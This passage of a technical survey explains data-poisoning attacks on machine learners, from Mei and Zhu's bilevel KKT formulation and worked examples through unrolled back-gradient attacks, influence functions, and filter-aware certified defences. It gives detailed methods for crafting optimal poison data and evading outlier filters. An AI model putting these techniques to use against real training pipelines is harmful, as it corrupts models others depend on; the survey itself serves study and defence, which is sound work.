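Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, describe an attack by two functions. The attacker's risk $R$ measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and the attacker's effort $E$ measures how much the data has changed. With $D_0$ for the original training data, $D$ for the altered data and $\mathbb{D}$ for the data sets the attacker is able to produce, the problem is

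$$\min_{D \in \mathbb{D}} \; R(w^*) + E(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \bigl\{ \mathcal{L}(D, w) : g(w) \le 0,\; h(w) = 0 \bigr\}.$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ express any constraints on the model. In the earlier notation, the attacker's objective is $A = -(R + E)$. To attack a new learner, the attacker only has to specify the loss, the constraints, the risk and the effort.

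In a second paper, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu distinguish two kinds of risk. In an "attractive" attack, the attacker has a target model, and the risk is the trained model's distance from it. In a "repulsive" attack, the attacker only wants the trained model to be far from the clean one. Most attacks up to 2012 were closer to the repulsive kind, since they aimed to cause errors without specifying what model should result.

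Mei and Zhu then replace the inner problem with its KKT conditions. With a multiplier $\lambda_i$ or $\mu_i$ for each constraint, these are

$$\nabla_w \bigl( \mathcal{L} + \lambda^\top g + \mu^\top h \bigr) = 0, \qquad \lambda_i g_i(w) = 0, \qquad g(w) \le 0, \quad h(w) = 0, \quad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The first equation requires the gradient of the loss to balance the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers. The second allows a nonzero multiplier only for a constraint that holds with equality at the solution. The attacker now has a single-level problem whose unknowns are the data, the parameters and the multipliers.

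This replacement is exact only if every point that satisfies the KKT conditions minimises the training loss, so Mei and Zhu require the learner's problem to be convex and regular. With a nonconvex loss, the conditions also hold at saddle points and local maxima. The attacker might then pick data that seems highly damaging, but only to a model that training would never produce.

### The general hypergradient

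For a learner without constraints, the KKT conditions shrink to $\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D, w^*(D)) = 0$. This holds for every data set $D$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $D$ is zero too:

$$\nabla^2_{wD}\mathcal{L} + H \, \frac{dw^*}{dD} = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{ww}\mathcal{L}.$$

$H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Solving for the response $dw^*/dD$ and putting it into the chain rule gives

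$$\frac{dA}{dD} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial D} - \bigl(\nabla^2_{wD}\mathcal{L}\bigr)^{\!\top} H^{-1} \, \frac{\partial A}{\partial w}.$$

The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{wD}\mathcal{L}$ measures how much a change in the data changes the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter, and $H^{-1}$ determines how far the parameters move in response. For a given change in the gradient, they move furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In the earlier one-parameter example, $H$ is 8 and the mixed derivative is $-2$, so the response is again $1/4$.

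The attacker can avoid inverting the Hessian $H$ by solving the linear system $Hv = \partial A/\partial w$ once, however many data points they control, and multiplying $v$ by the mixed derivatives. But a network with millions of parameters has a Hessian too large to store, which is one reason later attackers turned to unrolling.

For learners with constraints, Mei and Zhu collect the equalities among the KKT conditions into one function $f(D, w, \lambda, \mu) = 0$. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, or matrix of first derivatives, of $f$ with respect to $(w, \lambda, \mu)$. If $f$ has continuous derivatives and $J$ is invertible, then by the implicit function theorem the data uniquely determines the parameters and multipliers near the current solution, and their derivative with respect to the data is $-J^{-1}\,\partial f/\partial D$. The attacker needs the rows for $w$, which give the change in the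 learned parameters as the data changes.

The attacker must also be able to change the data continuously, which rules out label flips. $J$ has no inverse where the loss is flat, as in the earlier example with absolute distances. Adding a squared penalty on the parameters fixes this problem. Mei and Zhu note that penalised logistic regression, a classifier that estimates the probability of each class, has a positive definite Hessian, which is always invertible.

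### Hiding a warming trend

One of Mei and Zhu's examples can be solved by hand. It uses the number of days that Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares fits a line with a slope of $-0.1$ days a year. A fictitious attacker wants to hide this warming trend and may change the day counts but not the years. The attacker's risk is zero if the fitted slope is at least 0 and infinite otherwise, so the attacker looks for the smallest change to the counts that makes the line flat.

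Let $t_i$ be the year minus 1950, so that $t_i$ runs from $-50$ to 50 and sums to zero. The fitted slope is then $\sum t_i y_i / \sum t_i^2$, where $y_i$ is the day count and $\sum t_i^2 = 85{,}850$. If the attacker adds $\delta_i$ days to year $i$, the slope becomes

$$-0.1 + \frac{\sum_i t_i \delta_i}{85{,}850},$$

which reaches zero when $\sum t_i \delta_i = 8{,}585$.

Suppose first that the effort is the sum of squares, $\sum \delta_i^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\sum t_i\delta_i)^2 \le \sum t_i^2 \sum \delta_i^2$, with equality only when $\delta_i$ is proportional to $t_i$. The attack that needs the least effort is therefore $\delta_i = 0.1\,t_i$. It subtracts 5 days from 1900, adds 5 days to 2000, leaves 1950 unchanged and changes the other years in proportion.

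If the effort is instead the sum of absolute changes, $\sum |\delta_i|$, each day of change adds the same amount to the effort in any year. A day added to year $i$ contributes $t_i$ to the required total, so changes at the two ends have the most effect. The attacker needs at least $8{,}585/50 = 171.7$ days of change, and can achieve this minimum by adding them all to 2000.

Mei and Zhu report the same contrast. Under squared effort, every point shifts and the line pivots until it is flat, while under absolute effort only the rightmost point moves, by a lot. The absolute-effort solution isn't unique, though, because subtracting 171.7 days from the 1900 value, or splitting the change between the two end years, takes exactly the same effort.

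The choice matters because 172 extra days would be absurd. Lake Mendota's median ice cover is 102 days, according to the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *Madison Lakes Ice Summary*. The Wisconsin Alumni Association puts the minimum at 21 days and the record at 161, in the winter of 1880–81. An attacker can stay within those limits and still flatten the line, with less than one day more total change than an attack that ignores them. If 1900, 1901 and 2000 had all been median years, the attacker could lower 1900 to 21 days, raise 2000 to 161 and take about 32 days off 1901.

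Mei and Zhu suggest a defence based on such calculations, in which the defender works out which data an optimal attacker would alter and has analysts check those data first. For the absolute-effort attack, that means checking the extreme years. But the defender has to guess the attacker's effort function. An analyst looking for one year with a large error would probably miss a hundred shifts of five days or less.

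### Wine, spam and flipped labels

The other two experiments have no such explicit solution and use the hypergradient. In one, the victim is a linear support vector machine trained on 11 measurements of each of 1,600 wines to tell good from bad. The attacker wants alcohol to look like the only measurement that matters, and can change the measurements but not the labels. The target weights come from a second support vector machine, trained on labels that depend only on alcohol content. The attacker's effort is proportional to the sum of squared changes.

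The optimised attack brought the risk to zero with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point where the target model had zero hinge loss, needed 515. The optimised attack mostly changed the alcohol values, raising them sharply in the good wines. Mei and Zhu acknowledge that an analyst who knew where to look might notice.

The gradient in this experiment is simpler than the one in the 2012 attack on support vector machines. In the 2012 attack, the weights $\alpha_i$ of the points on the margin adjust as the poison moves. Mei and Zhu's formula holds every $\alpha_i$ fixed, so it is an approximation whenever some points lie exactly on the margin. But they move all the points at once, while the 2012 attack optimised one at a time.

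In the spam experiment, the victim is a logistic regression trained on 4,601 emails, and the attacker wants it to ignore the word "credit", which helps identify spam. The baseline attack deletes the word from every email, which takes an effort of 390. The optimised attack takes an effort of 232. It lowers the frequency of "credit" in spam and raises it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helps to separate them.

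Anticipating the learner's response saved the attacker 28% of the effort in one case and 41% in the other, compared with simple baselines. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and may edit every example. The paper's title calls the attacks "optimal", but the spam attack may be only a local optimum. The lake attacks are provably optimal, and Mei and Zhu state that their support vector machine problem is convex.

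Mei and Zhu handle label flips without gradients, and never solve the inner problem at all. They look for labels that the target model would fit well, in the hope that training on those labels will lead to the target. Each flip then has a fixed gain, equal to the drop in the target model's loss on that example. For logistic regression, the gain from flipping the label $y$ of an input $x$ is

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-y h(x)}\bigr) - \log\bigl(1 + e^{y h(x)}\bigr) = -y\,h(x),$$

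where $h(x)$ is the target model's score. So the attacker flips examples whose current labels the target model gets wrong, starting with those that offer the largest gain per unit of cost. This greedy method comes with a guarantee of at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{e}$, or 39%, of the best total gain within the budget. The guarantee covers the gain only. Mei and Zhu say themselves that the learner may not arrive at the target. They also write that they know of no earlier work on label flips, although their other 2015 paper cites the 2012 attack by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert.

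### Feature selection and recommender systems

Researchers soon applied the KKT approach to other learners. Zhu's publication list on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Machine Teaching* page includes attacks on topic models (2015), which sort documents by theme, and on autoregressive models (2016), which forecast a series from its past values.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked learners that choose which features to use. The best known is the LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero. The attacker adds points that maximise the LASSO's own objective on data without the poison. The victim was trained on 300 files to detect malicious PDFs from counts of 114 keywords. With less than 5% poison, the features the LASSO chose before and after the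 attack overlapped about as much as random choices would.

Xiao and colleagues show that an attacker can scramble the LASSO's feature selection. They conclude that the attacker can control it almost arbitrarily, which goes further than their experiment because they did not test whether an attacker could force the LASSO to choose particular features. Their explanation for the weakness is more convincing. The LASSO protects against random noise by accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, but poison adds more bias. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and spreads them over more features, was less affected.

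The attack worked about as well when the attacker optimised the poison on a separate sample of PDF files. But *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that for some feature selection problems, the LASSO is secure with high probability against attackers who cannot see the training data, but highly vulnerable to those who can. In these problems, each data set has one unstable feature that an attacker can get selected by adding a few poison points, and only an attacker who sees the data can tell which feature it is.

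Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, attacked recommender systems that give each user and each item a short list of numbers and predict a user's missing ratings from the product of the two lists. The attacker adds fake users, each of whom can rate only a limited number of items. The training problem is convex in either the users' numbers or the items' numbers alone, but not in both together, so it falls outside Mei and Zhu's conditions. Li and colleagues still use the KKT equations to get an approximate gradient. Their formula leaves out the poison's effect on genuine users' numbers, which in training would change through the items' numbers.

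In tests on film ratings, the attack raised prediction error more than random fake users did. But its fake users rated films chosen uniformly at random, so a statistical test could distinguish them from real users ($p < 0.05$). Li and colleagues then added random noise to each step and a term that rewards resemblance to normal ratings. The same test no longer found a difference ($p > 0.7$), and the attack was only slightly weaker. A different test might still catch these users.

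### Where the derivative does not exist

The LASSO's absolute-value penalty has a kink at zero, so it breaks the differentiability condition. For example, a learner might fit one parameter $w$ to a single number $p$ by minimising $\tfrac12 (w-p)^2 + |w|$. The trained value $w^*$ is 0 for $p$ between $-1$ and 1, and $p - 1$ for larger $p$. The derivative $dw^*/dp$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $p = 1$, where it is undefined. An attacker who starts at $p = 0.5$ computes a gradient of zero and stops, even though $p = 3$ would move the trained value to 2.

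Xiao and colleagues deal with part of this problem by using the KKT conditions to find the slope of the penalty at a weight of zero, which can be any number from $-1$ to 1. But their linear system for the response includes every feature. If the slope at a zero weight lies strictly between $-1$ and 1, a small change in the data leaves that weight at zero, so computing an exact derivative would require dropping that feature from the system.

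Inequality constraints can also leave $J$ without an inverse. Each one adds the equation $\lambda_i g_i(w) = 0$ to Mei and Zhu's system, and the matching row of $J$ contains $\lambda_i \nabla g_i$ and $g_i$. When a solution only just touches a constraint, $\lambda_i$ and $g_i$ can both be zero. The whole row is then zero, so $J$ is not invertible. In a support vector machine, this happens when a point is about to pass from one set to another, such as from the margin to the reserve.

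Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, replace the gradient with one-sided derivatives. (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems, whose models often have physical constraints.) In their illustration, the learner picks the smallest $y$ that satisfies $y \ge x$ and $y \ge -x$, which gives $y = |x|$. The attacker chooses $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ to maximise $x + 2y$, which equals $x + 2|x|$. This objective has no derivative at $x = 0$, but it rises by 3 per unit to the right and by 1 per unit to the left. The attacker therefore moves right and reaches the maximum of 3 at $x = 1$.

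For a general learner, Wang and colleagues find the one-sided response by solving a small auxiliary problem that approximates the loss quadratically and the constraints linearly. Constraints with nonzero multipliers must stay tight, while tight constraints with zero multipliers may stay tight or become slack, depending on the direction in which the data moves. The attacker picks the direction in which the objective improves fastest, takes a step, retrains the learner and repeats.

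They tested the method on a support vector machine that predicts lane changes from a car's sideways speed and its distance to the car in front. The attacker wanted the two features to have equal weight, and achieved this by slightly changing four data points. A standard gradient attack progressed more slowly and stopped early. The test covers only one small model. The convergence proof also makes the strong assumption that the attacker's objective is strongly convex in the data, which implies a single best data set. This assumption easily fails, as in the lake example, where many different sets of 101 day counts give the same flat line. One-sided derivatives also don't help on a flat stretch, such as the one around $p = 0.5$ in the LASSO example, because they are zero in both directions.

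*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) smooths the inner problem instead. The method adds a small squared penalty on the parameters, which makes the trained model unique, and replaces the non-smooth part of the loss with a rounded version called its Moreau envelope. For $|w|$, the envelope is $w^2/2\alpha$ when $|w| \le \alpha$ and $|w| - \alpha/2$ beyond that, so a parabola of width $2\alpha$ replaces the kink. The trained parameters can still have kinks as a function of the data, because the envelope's curvature jumps at $\pm\alpha$. The solver therefore computes gradients at several random points near the current data and uses them all to choose a direction. It gradually shrinks both the smoothing and the sampling region. Under further conditions at the limit, the method converges to a stationary point of the original problem, which need not be the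 strongest attack.

In the poisoning test, the learner was an elastic net, which combines the LASSO's penalty with that of ridge regression, trained on 100 artificial data points. The attacker could change the responses by at most about 17% of their length, or 3% in squared length. The attack raised the error on the validation data from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version of the algorithm, while the best of 2,000 random attacks raised it to 11.3. Sampling five gradients per step worked as well as sampling the 101 the theory requires, and took 3 seconds instead of 34. The test did not include an attacker who ignores the kinks and uses the ordinary implicit gradient, so it doesn't show how much the smoothing itself contributed.

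## Differentiating through training, 2017

By 2016, attackers had used the implicit formula against support vector machines, linear models and recommender systems, but not against neural networks. Two papers from 2017 extended the attacks to neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through the steps of training instead of using the formula. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, kept the formula but trained only the last layer of the network.

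### What the implicit formula costs

The formula contains the inverse of the Hessian $H$. For a model with $p$ parameters, $H$ has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. The largest network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has about 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian would take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the attacker would have to invert a new one after every update to the poison.

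Solving $Hv = \partial A/\partial w$ instead is much cheaper, because the attacker never has to write $H$ down. The product of $H$ with any vector $z$ is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the parameters move along $z$:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w + rz) - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w)}{r}$$

for a small number $r$. This takes two gradient computations. The method of conjugate gradients then finds $v$ by minimising $\tfrac12 v^\top H v - v^\top \partial A/\partial w$, which has its lowest point at the solution if $H$ is positive definite. Each round uses one Hessian-vector product. An exact solution can take $p$ rounds, but a good approximation usually arrives much sooner.

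The formula assumes that the training gradient is exactly zero, so it is inaccurate when the learner stops early. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, found the same problem in models that label an image by minimising an energy function. On a small problem, he tried stopping thresholds from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$, and anything looser than $10^{-4}$ gave bad search directions. Few people train a neural network to near that precision.

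### The loan from hyperparameter tuning

Tuning hyperparameters is also a bilevel problem, because hyperparameters affect the validation loss only through training. In *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, Bengio (2000) computed the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the hyperparameters. For quadratic training losses, he backpropagated through a Cholesky decomposition, a matrix factorisation used to solve linear equations. For other losses, he used the implicit function theorem.

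Domke defined the result of the inner optimisation as the output of a fixed number of steps, so it no longer had to converge, and differentiated through those steps. On a small image-denoising problem, the better versions of this method reached about the same training loss as the implicit method with only 15 steps and far fewer gradient computations overall.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks and treated the training data as hyperparameters. They started with ten blank images, labelled 0 to 9, and adjusted every pixel to lower the validation loss of a model trained on those images alone. An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss by flipping the sign of the gradient.

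### Five steps of training

The three-number example shows what unrolling computes. The learner fits $w$ to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the poison $p$. Halving the loss leaves its minimum where it was and makes its derivative $4w - 6 - p$, so one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1\,(4w_t - 6 - p) = 0.6\,w_t + 0.6 + 0.1\,p.$$

Each step therefore multiplies the derivative $dw/dp$ by 0.6 and adds 0.1. The starting value doesn't depend on $p$, so after $T$ steps

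$$\frac{dw_T}{dp} = 0.25\,(1 - 0.6^T).$$

After five steps this is about 0.231, against the exact 0.25.

Carrying derivatives forward in this way is expensive for an image, because every pixel of the poison needs its own derivative for every parameter. Reverse-mode differentiation, the method behind backpropagation, starts from the attacker's score and works back. Let $a$ be the derivative of the final score with respect to the parameters at the current step, and let $d$ collect the effect of the poison. The attacker starts with $a = \partial A/\partial w$ at the trained parameters $w_T$ and $d = 0$. Then, for $t = T-1$ down to 0 and with step size $\eta$, the attacker updates

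$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla^2_{wD}\mathcal{L}(w_t)\bigr)^{\!\top} a, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \eta\,H(w_t)\,a.$$

When the backward pass ends, the hypergradient is $d$ plus the direct effect $\partial A/\partial D$. Both updates are matrix-vector products that take little compute, so the pass takes time proportional to $T$, as training does.

Suppose the poison is at $p = 10$ and training starts from $w = 2$. After five steps, $w$ is 3.844, so $a$ starts at $2(w_5 - 2) = 3.689$. Each backward step adds $0.1a$ to $d$ and multiplies $a$ by 0.6, which gives a hypergradient of 0.851. This is the exact value for a learner that stops after five steps, while the value for a fully trained learner is 1. Putting $w_5$ into the implicit formula gives 0.922, which is wrong for both learners.

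### Running training backwards

The backward pass uses the parameters from every step of training. Maclaurin and colleagues consider a network whose parameters fill a gigabyte and change tens of thousands of times, so storing the whole path would take tens of terabytes. They reconstruct the path instead. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a velocity $u$ as well as the parameters:

$$u_{t+1} = \gamma u_t - (1-\gamma)\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha u_{t+1}.$$

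To undo a step, subtract $\alpha u_{t+1}$ from $w_{t+1}$ to recover $w_t$, compute the gradient there, and solve the first equation for $u_t$.

This fails on a real computer because solving for $u_t$ means dividing by $\gamma$, which is less than 1, and each division magnifies the rounding errors. The problem is fundamental because training leads many starting points to nearly the same result, and so discards information about where it began. In the three-number example, undoing one step multiplies any error by $1/0.6$, and undoing 60 steps multiplies it by about $2 \times 10^{13}$. Maclaurin and colleagues solve this by saving the digits that each multiplication by $\gamma$ would destroy. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, 200 times less than storing the path.

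Muñoz-González and colleagues reverse plain gradient descent, which has no velocity to use in the reversal. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier point, which the attacker is trying to recover. Their algorithm uses the gradient at the later point instead. In the example, this leads from $w_5 = 3.844$ back to 3.782 instead of 3.741, and after five steps back to 3.16 instead of 2. The hypergradient is still correct here because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a neural network they change along the path, so the hypergradient is approximate and becomes less accurate with larger steps, although the paper presents the reversal as exact.

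They could have skipped the reversal for networks of the size they attacked. The parameters of their largest network take up 1.8 megabytes, so storing 200 steps would take 360 megabytes. Domke had stored every step, and suggested saving occasional checkpoints and recomputing the rest if memory ran short. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, also from 2017, gives a reverse method that works even for training procedures that can't be run backwards. Later attacks on deep networks saved memory in other ways. MetaPoison, for example, unrolls only a few steps.

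### Spam, ransomware and digits

The full attack, called back-gradient optimisation, uses the same loop as the 2012 attack on support vector machines, moving one poison at a time with its label fixed. But in each round the attacker trains the model for only $T$ steps and gets the hypergradient from the backward pass.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on a collection of 4,601 emails and on a set of 1,079 programs, about half of them ransomware. They attacked logistic regression, Adaline (an early linear classifier trained on squared error) and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. Each model was trained on 100 examples, and the attacker knew everything about the model. With 15% poison, the error on the emails rose to as much as 30% for the linear models and 25% for the network. The network did no better than the linear models on the ransomware data.

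In a test on handwritten digits, the victim was a logistic regression trained on 1,000 images, and the attacker unrolled 60 training steps. Less than 6% poison almost doubled the error, while random label flips had much less effect. When the attacker aimed to have 8s classified as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and, as a side effect, slightly raised the error on 3s.

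The paper also measures how well poisons transfer between learners, which its authors believe had not been done before. The attacker knew the training data but optimised against a different kind of model from the victim's. Poisons made for one linear model worked about as well on the other. They did less, but still noticeable, damage to the small network. Poisons made for the network were much weaker against the linear models. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model would therefore do better with a linear surrogate, at least on these two data sets. This agrees with the later finding by Demontis and colleagues that simpler surrogates often work best.

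### The convolutional network that barely moved

The paper's title refers to deep learning, and its last experiment attacks a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. This network, with its 450,000 parameters, was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6. The attacker added ten poisons and adjusted each of them twice. They raised the error slightly, but not significantly. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while random flips raised it only to 2.1%. The poisons also didn't transfer between the two models. Those made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those made for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random flips did.

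Muñoz-González and colleagues infer that deep networks seem to be more resilient than other learners, at least in this simple case and with less than 1% poison, and they call for a more systematic study. But the experiment can't show whether the network was resilient or the optimiser was weak. The images poisoned for the network looked the same as the originals, whereas those made for logistic regression had visibly changed. They suggest this is because of the shape of the network's decision function, as with the tiny changes that fool a trained network at test time. But a search that stalled close to its starting point would produce the same pictures, and unfinished training, an approximate reversal and optimising the poisons one by one all make a stall more likely.

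The paper's conclusion that an attacker who controls a small share of the data can significantly compromise neural networks thus depends on the network with ten hidden neurons. Muñoz-González and colleagues published code for the two linear models and a small network, but not for the convolutional one.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang, who published a few months earlier, start from a question that statisticians had studied since the 1970s. How would a fitted model change if one training example counted slightly more? Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$ to the average training loss over $n$ examples. Differentiating the optimality condition, as in the implicit formula, gives

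$$\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w^*),$$

where $\ell(z, w)$ is the loss on $z$ and $H$ is now the Hessian of the average loss. This is the influence of $z$ on the parameters. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated change is $\tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla_w\ell(z, w^*)$, with no retraining. In effect the method replaces the loss near $w^*$ with a quadratic and takes a single Newton step, a jump towards the quadratic's lowest point.

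For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the fit is 4, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower it to 2.5. The true answer is 2. The prediction is off because the method assumes a tiny change to the data, and the 10 is a quarter of it. If the data are instead 300 numbers that average 2, plus a single 10, the predicted fall from removing the 10 is 0.0265 and the true fall is 0.0266.

If the attacker alters an input instead of removing it, the same steps lead to the hypergradient. Koh and Liang state that their attack is mathematically equivalent to those of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu. They add a faster computation, which uses Hessian-vector products with either conjugate gradients or a random estimate that processes one training example at a time.

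### Dogs and fish

Their victim was Inception v3, a large image network, trained to tell dogs from fish on 900 pictures of each. They froze every layer except the top one. Training the top layer alone is the same as fitting a logistic regression to the features the frozen layers compute, so the inner problem is convex and the implicit formula applies directly. The gradient still passes through the frozen layers to reach the pixels.

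The attacker picks one test image that the model classifies correctly, then alters training images, but not their labels, to raise the loss on that test image. In each of 100 rounds, the attack moves every pixel in the chosen training images slightly in the direction of the sign of the hypergradient, then retrains the top layer. Koh and Liang attacked 591 test images separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 335 of the test images (57%). Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another experiment, altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog. That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and it was the one the model was least sure about.

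The changes are invisible because each altered image rounds to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the poison, so the attacker has to deliver images at higher precision. The frozen network amplifies the change. The pixels move by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but the features move by about that whole distance, so a defender who inspects the features might notice. Koh and Liang expect the attack to get harder with more training data.

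### How far to trust an influence estimate

The formula holds in all of these cases. Koh and Liang ran one test on a network with every layer trained, a convolutional network with just 2,616 parameters. It had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal, a fix known as damping. Predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

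Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success did not extend far. They trained small networks on a data set of iris flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, and compared the ranking of training examples by influence with the ranking from retraining. With one hidden layer of five neurons, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), it fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

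Part of the explanation is that the damped formula describes adjusting a trained model, while the victim retrains from scratch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that, with a standard approximation to the Hessian, the formula describes a model that starts from its final parameters and shifts its loss on one example while staying close to its old parameters and outputs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists both unfinished training and this difference in starting point as large sources of error.

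Damped estimates still carry information. The most recent tests, both on small language models, are in *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences with a given property from the training data, checked that the model no longer learned it, and then tested whether influence estimates would have identified those sentences. On average they did, but the results varied by property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples had the property. For reflexives such as "himself" the figure was 30%, while a plain keyword search found them perfectly. For facts it was at most 35%.

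Unrolling avoids the false assumptions about convergence, and Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) uses it to compute exact influence for large models. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes its predictions as near-perfect. Lee and colleagues found a limit when they trained a model with 86 million parameters on web text and arithmetic and unrolled all 30,518 steps. In the three-number example, $a$ shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each backward step, but in their run it grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$. Almost half the scores overflowed. Capping the growth kept the scores finite but left them nearly useless, with rank correlations of about 0.2 between predicted and actual changes after retraining. Maclaurin and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem in 2015, when large step sizes made training chaotic and the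 gradient uninformative after only 50 steps.

Unrolling worked well over windows of 100 steps, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 on a model with 152 million parameters. But the rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, for which the correlation with the original rankings was at most 0.09. A poisoner seldom knows the victim's seed, so even an exact hypergradient from one simulated run may be a poor estimate of the victim's.

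## Attack and defence on linear models, from 2017

Most of the learners in these attacks trained on all the data they received. A more careful defender would first discard suspicious points, and early attacks made this easy. The 2012 attack on a linear support vector machine, for example, pushed its poison all the way to a corner of the permitted box. From 2017, researchers studied attackers who plan for the defender's filter. They worked mainly with linear models, whose training is a convex problem, so they could sometimes calculate an upper limit on the damage as well as search for a strong attack.

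### A filter with a bound on the damage

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) consider a defender who removes outliers and then trains a classifier on the rest. The defender uses two filters. The sphere filter removes points too far from the centroid (the average) of their class. The slab filter removes points too far from their class centroid along the direction that joins the two centroids. Let $F$ be the set of points that pass both filters. Given $n$ clean points, the attacker may add $\varepsilon n$ poisons, all of them in $F$.

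The attacker's problem is hard because the attacker and the learner care about different losses. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the attacker's loss with a larger one that the two sides share. With enough data, the test loss is close to $L_c(w)$, the average loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so adding the average loss on the poison, $L_p(w)$, can only increase the total:

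$$L_c(w) \le L_c(w) + \varepsilon L_p(w).$$

The right side is what the learner minimises in training, up to a constant factor. If the attacker tries to maximise the same quantity, the game becomes zero-sum, and for any parameters $w$ at all,

$$\max_{D' \subseteq F} \, \min_{w'} \bigl[ L_c(w') + \varepsilon L_p(w') \bigr] \;\le\; L_c(w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(w; x, y).$$

This holds because the learner could always have chosen $w$, and the average loss on the poison cannot exceed the loss on the worst point in $F$. The right side doesn't depend on the poison, so a defender can compute it before any attack. Minimising it over $w$ gives the tightest bound, and this is a convex problem if the loss is convex.

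The same calculation produces an attack. Each step of gradient descent on the bound finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current $w$. The points collected over $\varepsilon n$ steps form a candidate poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues found that this attack often came close to the bound. Even with simple filters, the dog-and-fish classifier from Koh and Liang's experiments and a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s were resilient, but adding 3% poison raised the test error of a classifier of IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%.

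The bound assumes that training and test losses are close, that the filter loses no important clean points, and that the poison cannot move the filter. It can also be loose. Suppose the three-number learner faces two poisons, and a filter confines them to the range from 0 to 4. The bound on the total squared error is 10, and the attack reaches it exactly by placing one poison at 0 and the other at 4. But these poisons cancel out, so the fit and the error on the clean numbers both stay at 2. Placing both poisons at 4 would move the fit to 2.8 and raise the clean error to 3.92, the most possible here. The example is extreme, but when an attacker maximises the shared loss, some of that loss may come from the poison itself.

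### Poisoning a regression

A regression model predicts a number instead of a class, so the attacker can adjust each poison point's response gradually along with its inputs. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, using the implicit formula for the hypergradient. They describe their work as the first on poisoning regression, although Mei and Zhu had poisoned a regression three years earlier to flatten the trend it fitted to Lake Mendota's ice data.

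The baseline attack of Jagielski and colleagues adapts the LASSO attack by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues. It copies training points, replaces each response $y$ (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) with $1-y$, and then adjusts the inputs, but not the responses, to maximise the loss on the clean training data. Jagielski and colleagues also tried rounding the starting responses to 0 or 1, optimising the responses along with the inputs, and maximising the loss on separate validation data instead.

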